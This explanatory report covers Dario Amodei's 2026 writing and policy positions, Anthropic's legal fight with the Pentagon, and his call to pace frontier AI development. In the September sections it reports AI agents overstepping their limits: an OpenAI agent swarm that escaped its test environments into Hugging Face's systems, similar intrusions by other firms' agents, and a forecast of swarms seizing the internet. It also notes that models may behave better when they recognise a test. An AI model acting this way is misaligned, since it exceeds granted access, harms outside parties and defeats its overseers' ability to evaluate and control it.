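His second remedy was to give democracies AI that could resist autocracies, which he said was why Anthropic supplied American defence and intelligence agencies. The third was that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He treated mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda as "bright red lines". He did not rule out autonomous weapons or strategic advice from AI, because both have legitimate uses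 in defending a democracy. But he worried that a drone army might need too few "fingers on the button", and suggested that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee it.

He also wanted an international taboo on the worst abuses and closer public scrutiny of AI companies, including their ties to governments.

### Wealth that could "break society"

Amodei feared that AI could undermine democracy even if nobody set out to seize power. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". His benchmark was the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune equalled about 2% of America's annual output at the height of the Gilded Age. The same share today would be roughly $600 billion. Elon Musk already had nearly $700 billion, before most of AI's economic effects, and Amodei could imagine personal fortunes in the trillions.

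Amodei's argument was mainly about political power. Ordinary people have leverage over a democratic government because it needs their labour to run the economy. If AI does most of the work, as his jobs forecast implies it eventually might, that leverage disappears, and the social contract may disappear with it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reported in February that he also disliked how power in AI, his own industry, had become concentrated "overnight" and by accident.

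Amodei proposed progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. He told billionaires it was in their interest to support a well-designed tax, because otherwise they would get a bad one designed by a mob. A fight over a proposed billionaire tax in California soon made the warning somewhat more plausible. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the measure but urged Democrats not to ignore the anger behind it. Amodei also thought the rich had a duty to give, and he and Anthropic's other founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Fortune reports that he thought companies might, in the long run, be able to keep paying employees who no longer produced economic value.

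Mowshowitz replied that people would lose their leverage no matter how the wealth was distributed. That seems right, and it is a problem for the tax proposal. A tax can keep people out of poverty, but a government that no longer needs their work could repeal it. The proposal is therefore much safer if voters can secure it while employers and governments still depend on them.

### Why he called a slowdown "untenable"

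Near the end of the essay, Amodei admitted that reducing one danger can make another worse. Taking time to build AI carefully makes a loss of control less likely, but it might let an autocracy get ahead. The tools that democracies need to resist autocracies could create tyranny at home. An overreaction to bioterrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

Amodei wrote that stopping "or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce a deal. He thought only "a slight moderation" was possible, and it relied on the buffer he had hoped since 2025 to gain from chip controls.

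Amodei called the situation a trap, in which the prize was so valuable that civilisation could hardly restrain itself. Quartz agreed but wrote that he was "standing in it, collecting revenue".

The argument gives a company a fair reason not to stop alone. It is much weaker against a law that binds every American company, because if chip controls worked as well as Amodei hoped, China could advance only slowly. The measured American lead of about eight months would allow a delay of some months, but not of several years, so much depends on what counts as "substantially", and he gave no figure.

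In 2023 Amodei told senators that a substantial slowdown might be necessary. Anyone who believes that a slowdown is both necessary and impossible should be far gloomier than Amodei was in January 2026, when he wrote that humanity's odds were good.

Harlan Stewart of MIRI noticed that the burden of proof had also shifted from people who thought the technology was safe enough to people who thought it wasn't. Anthropic had written in 2023 that people should assume they might be in a pessimistic scenario unless they had enough evidence that they were not. In the essay, Amodei wrote that much stronger action might eventually be justified but would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

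Mowshowitz complained that Amodei did not even propose building the capacity to slow down later. This is perhaps the most damaging criticism of the passage, because it holds even if Amodei was right about the politics of January 2026. Governments can work out how to verify a pause and draft the law for it years before they agree to one. By September, Amodei himself was calling for slower progress.

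### The charge of nationalism

Other critics thought Amodei's treatment of China would help bring about the danger he described. They argued that autocracy describes how a country governs itself, and that outsiders should ask whether the country is aggressive abroad. China's surveillance state is terrible for people in China, they said, but that doesn't mean Beijing would use AI to conquer anyone. They also accused Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself, its rival feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. They wanted international institutions to govern AI, and noted that he never mentioned the United Nations.

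Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls but not about such an openly adversarial approach. He thought the United States was presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

Amodei's partial answer is that a government that behaves cautiously because its rivals can hurt it might behave differently once they can't, so China's past conduct is a poor guide to what it would do with a decisive lead. But a Chinese official could apply the same reasoning to the United States, with better evidence, since Amodei had openly proposed that democracies use AI to gain military superiority. If powerful AI might neutralise nuclear weapons, as he suggested, then an American lead threatens China's deterrent too. He had not given up on cooperation, since he proposed an international taboo on the worst abuses. But he offered China little reason to believe that a victorious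 coalition would leave it alone, so his strategy probably does make the race more intense.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

The limit that Amodei set for democracies was already under negotiation when he published it. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

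That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop those two. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The essay came out during this exchange, and the government later included it in the official record of its decision.

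On 24 February Amodei met the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

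Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and gave different reasons for the two exceptions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". But he thought current models were too unreliable to control them, and he had offered to help the department improve them.

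Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) suggests that a contract for "any lawful purpose" already excludes both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, because the first is unlawful and the second would probably violate international law at present. The example of purchased data helps answer this argument, since Amodei was worried about surveillance that is lawful only because legislators never imagined what AI could do with the data.

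### The government's response

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems.

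Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and that the company had grown more hostile in the press.

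The department has a serious argument even without the claim of sabotage. In a democracy, elected officials and the laws that bind them should decide how the armed forces fight. A commander can't base plans on a tool whose supplier might object during a battle. Amodei himself wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it was free to choose another supplier.

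The claim that Anthropic might sabotage its models is much weaker. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it can't see the department's prompts, and can't change a model or shut it down after delivery, so the two exceptions were written promises that it had no technical means to enforce. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a new draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here." Amodei also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

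### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the ban on 26 March, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had given it no chance to respond before imposing the penalties. She also ruled that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under the statute before her, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She wrote that the department could buy its AI from another company but could not punish Anthropic for criticising it.

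The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and was more sympathetic to the government from the start. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology was the defense secretary's responsibility.

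Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, summarises Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent. She read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data, and thought the law's history concerned hostile states rather than a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

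Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

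The two rulings differ mostly on how far judges should defer to a defense secretary. A reader can accept the majority's view that judges should defer a great deal and still conclude from the evidence Lin collected that nobody in the department seriously expected Anthropic to sabotage Claude.

### Too strict or too weak

The administration considered any limit beyond the law too strict. Amodei's own ranking of possible abusers of power gives that objection some support, because it included AI companies, and it is odd to rely on one of them to protect Americans from their government. But declining to sell something is a much smaller power than commanding an army, and he had offered to help the department move to another supplier. His refusal would have blocked the department's plans only if no other company could do the work.

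Other critics considered the limits too weak. Both exceptions are narrow, and the objection to autonomous weapons would no longer apply once the models became reliable. The limits also offer very little protection to foreigners. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, including 120 children. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have crossed its red lines.

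That answer follows from how he had framed the limit. A rule against becoming "more like our autocratic adversaries" mostly concerns what a government does to its own citizens. Democracies have bombed civilians by mistake, and sometimes deliberately, without turning into dictatorships, so the rule gives little guidance on how to use AI in war. The limit was also strangely narrow for someone who feared that AI would make military power overwhelming.

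Amodei did show that he would accept a large cost to keep the limit. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The refusal did much less to restrain the government. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in it were "safety theater". In June a presidential memo required suppliers to get approval before disabling or modifying models that the military depends on. By September, Constantin reports, the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, and it has since stopped using the company's products. Only legal limits would also bind the suppliers that replaced Anthropic. Amodei had suggested in the essay that Congress pass new civil-liberties laws against such abuses, or even that the country amend its constitution.

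## June to September 2026: From mandatory testing to a call to slow down

In June 2026, while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still in the courts, Amodei published the essay "Policy on the AI Exponential". For the past year he had asked mostly for transparency legislation, but he now thought disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted the government to require safety tests of the most capable models and to have the power to block a dangerous release. Anthropic published two policy frameworks on 10 June. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that one covered this power and the other covered economic safeguards for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

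### From disclosure to testing

A disclosure law requires a company to reveal what its tests found, but the company can still release the model the same day, even if the results are alarming. The law relies on customers, journalists or legislators to respond by putting pressure on the company. That is tolerable when each model is only slightly more capable than the last. But METR has measured that the length of task models can complete doubles every four months. If that continues, a legislature that takes a year to respond will be dealing with models the companies have already replaced.

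In January, Amodei still thought that stricter rules should wait for stronger evidence of particular dangers. By June he had returned to roughly the position he took in his 2023 Senate testimony.

Amodei modeled his proposal on aviation, where a regulator certifies a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground it later if something goes wrong. He proposed comparable tests for four kinds of risk, which fits his January rule that governments should intervene as surgically as possible. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, made a similar comparison in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News: "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures."

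But aviation regulators know far more about what they are testing. Engineers understand why wings fail and have a century of crashes to learn from. An AI regulator could test fairly directly whether a model can break into a computer network or give useful help with a pathogen, by setting it those tasks. It is much harder to test whether a model would turn on the people using it, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. A certificate would therefore protect better against misuse than against a loss of control.

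It is also surprising that Amodei wanted to give this power to a government that had tried to cut off his company less than four months earlier. An official who can block a dangerous model might also block a harmless one because its maker had annoyed the president. Congress could reduce that danger by writing narrow grounds for refusal into the law, letting judges review each decision, and limiting the tests to a few named risks.

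The essay's other proposals concerned jobs, civil liberties and a coalition of democracies. Amodei supported two jobs policies that month, each suited to a different future. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a worse one, so it helps only if there are other jobs to take. A universal basic income would still help if there were none. He didn't know which future to expect, so it made sense to support both. The Pentagon dispute had shown why a law on civil liberties was necessary. The coalition proposal dated back to his 2024 entente strategy.

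### Do testing rules protect incumbents?

Critics often say that safety rules protect the companies that are already ahead. Suppose testing a model costs $20 million. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the tests, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a blog post about Amodei's September essay, Trent (2026) argued that the word "frontier" sounds statesmanlike but serves to protect leading companies from competition.

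Legislators can deal with much of this by exempting small companies. If a testing law used the $500 million revenue threshold of the California and New York laws, the smallest company it covered would spend 4% of its revenue on the $20 million test. A company that wants to compete at the frontier already has to spend far more than that on chips, so testing is unlikely to keep it out.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the charge in a form that exemptions don't address. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, says that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He argues that such a law would cost Anthropic little and its large rivals more.

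That is probably true, but it is also what should happen if Amodei's "race to the top" works. A company that adopts a good practice early can comply cheaply when the practice becomes law. An outsider can't tell from this whether the company acted out of conviction or for advantage. A better test is whether Anthropic supports rules that could seriously hurt it. A power to block releases is one such rule, since officials could use it against Claude.

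### Faster self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident

On 12 September Amodei went much further in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of about 3,800 words. He urged the leading companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He called this pacing and distinguished it from stopping. Three days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with the warning that led Evan Hubinger to estimate the chance of extinction. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reports that Amodei gave two main reasons for his new caution: AI's ability to improve itself, and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

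The first is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. The danger is that new models could arrive faster than people can examine them. Suppose a company takes eight months to develop its next model, and each model halves the time needed for the one after it. The next three models would take eight, four and two months. If a thorough safety examination takes three months, the company could finish examining the first model before the second was ready, but the third would be ready before the second had been fully examined. Because the second model would already have helped build the third, a hidden flaw could pass from one to the other.

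The incident took place in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke out of OpenAI's test environments and into Hugging Face's systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws to escape.

Amodei's earlier evidence came mostly from staged experiments, which did not persuade sceptics. This time the victim was a real company that had no part in the test. By mid-October, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) had listed intrusions into other organisations' systems by agents from Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI.

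It is less obvious that the incident calls for slower progress. One could conclude that OpenAI needed a better-sealed test environment and staff who acted on warnings, and it could have had both without delaying any model. The case for slowing down is stronger if OpenAI missed the signs because it was in a hurry, or if the next generation of agents will be able to escape environments that would have held this one. The second seems likely, because the skills that make an agent useful for finding security flaws are much the same as the ones it would need to escape.

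### A swarm that could take over the internet

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, quotes Amodei as writing that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Trent adds that the swarm would set up a persistent botnet, a hard-to-remove network of hijacked computers, and might cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

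The forecast covers March to September 2027, so it is too early to score. It describes what a swarm could do, and Amodei gave no probability that one would try. Even so, this was one of his most specific warnings, with a date, a mechanism and a cost. A disaster on that scale would leave people alive and able to recover, so it is much closer to the lesser catastrophes that his 25% may include than to extinction.

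As a rough check, at the rate in METR's figures of one doubling every four months, models could complete tasks about three times as long after 6 months and eight times as long after 12. That is a big improvement, but it doesn't show that a swarm could defeat every defender, especially as defenders would have better AI too. In January Amodei thought defenders had a better chance against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. Parmy Olson, who covers technology for Bloomberg Opinion, mentioned his "tendency to exaggerate" and his forecast about white-collar jobs, but a forecast about how quickly businesses adopt AI is a poor guide to one about an escaped swarm.

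### Three steps

As a first step, Amodei proposed that every frontier company take in embedded evaluators, outside safety testers with continuing, employee-like access, including offices, badges and company laptops. He named METR as an organisation that might supply them. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Access to training matters because tests of a finished model can give misleading results.

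He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable and said Anthropic would take it whatever its rivals did. He also cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

The second step was coordination among the frontier companies in democratic countries, with their governments' help. ABC News quotes Amodei's hope for "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". "Unchecked" could mean that a company with good enough safeguards might go as fast as it liked, which would make the limit softer than it first appears.

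The third was for democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while keeping export controls on chips. Amodei described several levels of agreement, in order of difficulty:

1. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or letting users do so.
2. Testing of models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, possibly through a global standards body.
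3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage, while potentially greatly improving safety". He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent.

The missile treaties are an imperfect precedent. They capped arsenals of roughly similar size, while a speed limit would hold China behind the United States. The gap is about eight months, and at half the present speed China would need 16 months to cover the same distance. Amodei was asking China to accept this while the United States continued to deny it the chips it would need to catch up. Governments could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but neither the United States nor China has a comparable way to see how fast the other's models are improving.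 Embedded evaluators might provide one, if China ever agreed to let foreigners work inside its laboratories.

Still, Beijing has some reason to be interested in a speed limit, because it would slow American companies too. If Beijing feared a runaway AI system, it would have most to fear from those companies, which would probably build one first.

### What slowing down would gain

Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one. His Senate testimony that year helps explain why, since he thought truly autonomous systems were still more than two or three years away. A six-month pause would have ended long before researchers had anything like the July swarm to study. By September 2026 they had observed dangerous behaviour and, as Amodei conceded in the essay, still understood only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

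He wanted the extra time for safety and alignment work of this kind. How much time a slowdown would provide depends on who takes part. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and both sides had been making one month's worth of progress each month. The leader then slows to a fraction *s* of that speed while its rival continues at a fraction *f*. The rival will catch up after

T = L / (f − s)

months, and by then the leader will have delayed its own progress by

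D = (1 − s) × T

months. With a lead of eight months, a leader that slows to half speed while its rival does not slow at all (f = 1) keeps its lead for 16 months and delays its progress by eight. A leader that stops completely loses its lead after eight months and also gains a delay of eight. Pacing spreads the delay over a longer period, which may make it more useful and easier to accept, but a country that slows alone can never gain more delay than the lead it started with.

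The same arithmetic explains why Amodei needed all three steps. A company that slows alone can use only its own short lead, but American companies that slow together can use the country's whole lead over China. If China also slows to three-quarters of its former speed while American companies go at half speed, the delay doubles to 16 months. If both sides slow equally, the lead never runs out. Chip controls help in either case because they lengthen the lead or slow China down. This repeats the buffer argument, but Amodei was now proposing to use the buffer.

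Even 16 months would be much shorter than the 5 to 10 years that Amodei, in April 2025, thought a reliable "MRI" for AI models might take. Safety researchers also use AI models, so slower progress in models could slow their research too. Pacing helps only if it slows capabilities more than it slows safety research, and to be sure of that, a company would have to shift staff and computing power towards safety. Amodei said Anthropic would redouble its efforts on safety.

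### January and September compared

| Subject | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Substantial slowing is "fundamentally untenable"; a "slight moderation" may be possible | The frontier companies must slow the growth of capabilities |
| Rival companies | If one holds back, others will build powerful AI nearly as fast | They should agree on common standards and limits on speed |
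| Authoritarian states | No visible way to persuade them to stop or to enforce a deal | Several levels of agreement are worth trying |
| Law | Disclosure first, stricter rules if the evidence requires them | Mandatory tests and a power to block releases, as he had proposed in June |
| Cyberattacks | Serious, but defenders have a better chance than against biological weapons | A swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months |
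| Chips for China | Do not sell them | No change |
| Building powerful AI | Continue, with safeguards | Continue, but more slowly |

Amodei had reversed his view of agreements to slow down. In January he had treated competition between companies and between countries as a fact that made a slowdown hopeless, but in September he treated it as a problem that negotiators might solve. He had not changed his mind about chips or about whether Anthropic should build powerful AI.

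The size of the reversal is harder to judge because Amodei did not quantify "substantially" in January or "only somewhat fast" in September. If pacing means a delay of a month or two, it is hardly more than the "slight moderation" he had already allowed, but halving the speed of progress for a year or more would be something he had recently described as untenable.

The evidence Amodei cited explains part of the change. In January he had made much stronger action conditional on better evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and in 2025 he had said much the same about cooperation with China. The July break-in was concrete, and it affected people outside the company responsible. He was fairly consistent about whether a slowdown was desirable, and he took the new evidence seriously.

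The timing shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Amodei had already concluded in June that disclosure alone was not enough, a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. He also expected recursive self-improvement. In January he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help, so it would have surprised him only if it came even sooner.

The evidence also has little bearing on whether a slowdown is feasible, the question on which most of his January argument had rested, because proof that AI is dangerous doesn't stop a rival from building it. But more people in the industry were now saying they wanted to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a July statement in which senior employees of several leading laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not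 to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI said it would work with other laboratories on safety, with or without government support. An agreement therefore looked less hopeless than it had in January. Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei published, though his proposals look too detailed to be only a reaction to it.

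If the January essay was wrong about what was possible, the mistake wasted eight months that governments could have spent building the capacity to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz had wanted Amodei to propose building that capacity.

### The CBS interview

The day after the essay appeared, CBS broadcast an interview with Amodei on *Sunday Morning*. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* comes from his remark that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. In 2025 he had accused companies and the government of "sugar-coating" AI's effect on jobs, but this charge was much harsher. He could make it more easily than most because he had been warning the public of catastrophe since 2023.

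In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, Amodei calls that growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down". According to the title of the accompanying video, he said he didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress. This is an odd admission, because he had been predicting exponential progress for years and wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. He may have meant that he expected this progress but hadn't quite absorbed what it would be like to live through. If so, the change in September was based on experience as well as evidence, which is understandable but hard for anyone else to assess.

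In television interviews that Sunday, Olson reports, Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon, who had written that AI's developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of 2030. Amodei had never attached a date to his 25% estimate. Agreeing with Coxon gave a date by which extinction was possible, but no probability.

### Support and opposition in the industry

Other executives endorsed the essay within hours. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). He promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, and said it would not go public that year.

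In ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman says he expects progress to remain rapid, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and other safety measures have significant costs. On this account, a slowdown is a side effect of proper safety work. That would be easier to agree on than a numerical speed limit but much harder to check, since a company could always say its safety work had slowed it down.

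Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. This is a serious problem for the second step, because the company that refuses to slow down gains the most from the others' restraint. Either a law has to bind Meta too, or the other companies have to be far enough ahead that Meta's refusal doesn't matter to them.

### Who should decide

Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere and right about the danger of a commercial race, but objected to letting the industry design its own supervision. He argued that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation have neither the guaranteed access nor the threat of fines. He also asked who would pay them. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees working beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at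 Anthropic. If Anthropic's own backers pay them well, they will have the same interests as the people they are checking. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron while taking large fees from it.

Karpf went too far in saying that Amodei simply wanted the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei had asked for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases, and his September essay also called for government involvement. But Karpf's criticism of the first step is sound. An evaluator with a badge and a laptop can learn a lot and may embarrass the company by publishing it, but cannot stop a training run. Anthropic could also withdraw the access. Legislators could fix most of these problems by making access compulsory and paying the evaluators from a levy on the whole industry. The September essay left much of the law's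 content open. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the outline that Amodei published in November.

Karpf also pointed out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A company will find it harder to slow down once it has sold shares and promised growth to thousands of investors. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, was more suspicious and called the executives' apocalyptic talk a "misdirection play". He complained that they described an existential threat as if they were passive witnesses and somebody else ought to prevent it. This complaint is less fair to Amodei's essay than to most, because he committed his own company to one of the three steps without waiting for anyone else, although it was the least demanding of them.

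### Too weak a warning

Olson thought that if Amodei truly agreed with Coxon, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially on systems that could build their own successors. She cited leading biologists' 1974 moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments. She doubted that stopping would ruin the company. Many businesses prefer smaller and cheaper models, and most have yet to work out how to use the ones they have, so Anthropic could still make a lot of money in the "more boring role of IT provider".

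The biologists showed that scientists can stop voluntarily, and they resumed once they had agreed on containment rules. But they were a small community, and none of them risked losing a trillion-dollar market to a colleague who continued. Amodei would presumably answer Olson that if Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google would continue with one fewer cautious competitor. Given the size of the lead, a halt by one company gains very little time. It might persuade others to follow, but nobody can know how many would, because no frontier company has tried it for long.

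Olson also wrote that over the past year Anthropic and OpenAI had, for competitive reasons, obscured details of how their models process information, which made the models harder to monitor. This criticism is harder to answer, because Anthropic doesn't need a treaty or a government waiver to reverse that decision.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

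Amodei had anticipated the difficulty in his essay, which asked the government to mediate safety talks between the companies "or at least enable" them with a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down. According to Huamani, they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". But competition makes it very difficult for a company to slow down alone, as the employees' statement in July acknowledged. An agreement between companies might make a slowdown work, but it also exposes them to a lawsuit. Three executives endorsing a rival's essay on social media seems weak evidence of a binding deal, but the suit gives their lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed discussions that pacing would require.

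The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. Karpf has much the same worry, and a law that set the limits publicly would largely address it.

### Trump, Xi and the incident channel

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days. Hendrix quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he conceded that the government could add guardrails. In five national polls in 2026, however, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences in the wording of the question probably explain some of that range.

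Trump was nonetheless willing to discuss AI with China. President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month, and on 26 September the two governments announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) adds that they agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the "next round" in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such steps could keep problems from escalating.

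The channel falls short of even the easiest agreement on Amodei's list, because neither country promised to give anything up. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, though, the United States could use the channel to tell Beijing quickly that this was an accident and not an act of war. The channel is also some evidence against Amodei's January view that there was no way to make progress with Beijing. But the Cold War comparison is discouraging. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and took nine more years to sign their first treaty limiting missiles, while Amodei had just warned that a swarm might be able to take over the internet within a year.

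## October and November 2026: Draft laws, unilateral steps and the dispute over building AI at all

Amodei's September essay left most details of a law on pacing for later. On 16 October, before he had supplied them, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. On 30 November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei asked for stricter legislation and listed the steps Anthropic was taking in the meantime.

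### The leaked bill and the five principles

The essay proposes five principles for laws that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The clearest differences from the bill concern testing and the powers of the states:

| Subject | Bill published in October | Essay of November |
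|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators need no licence | The government, or third parties with a licence |
| Stopping a model | The government must show a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Mandatory testing comes with a power to block both releases and internal training |
| State laws | Federal law overrides some of them | Federal law sets a minimum, and states can go further |

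The bill would have required the government to show that a model was dangerous before stopping it. This fits poorly with the aviation comparison Amodei made in June, because an aircraft stays grounded when nobody can tell whether it is safe, while under the bill a model with the same uncertainty would have gone on sale.

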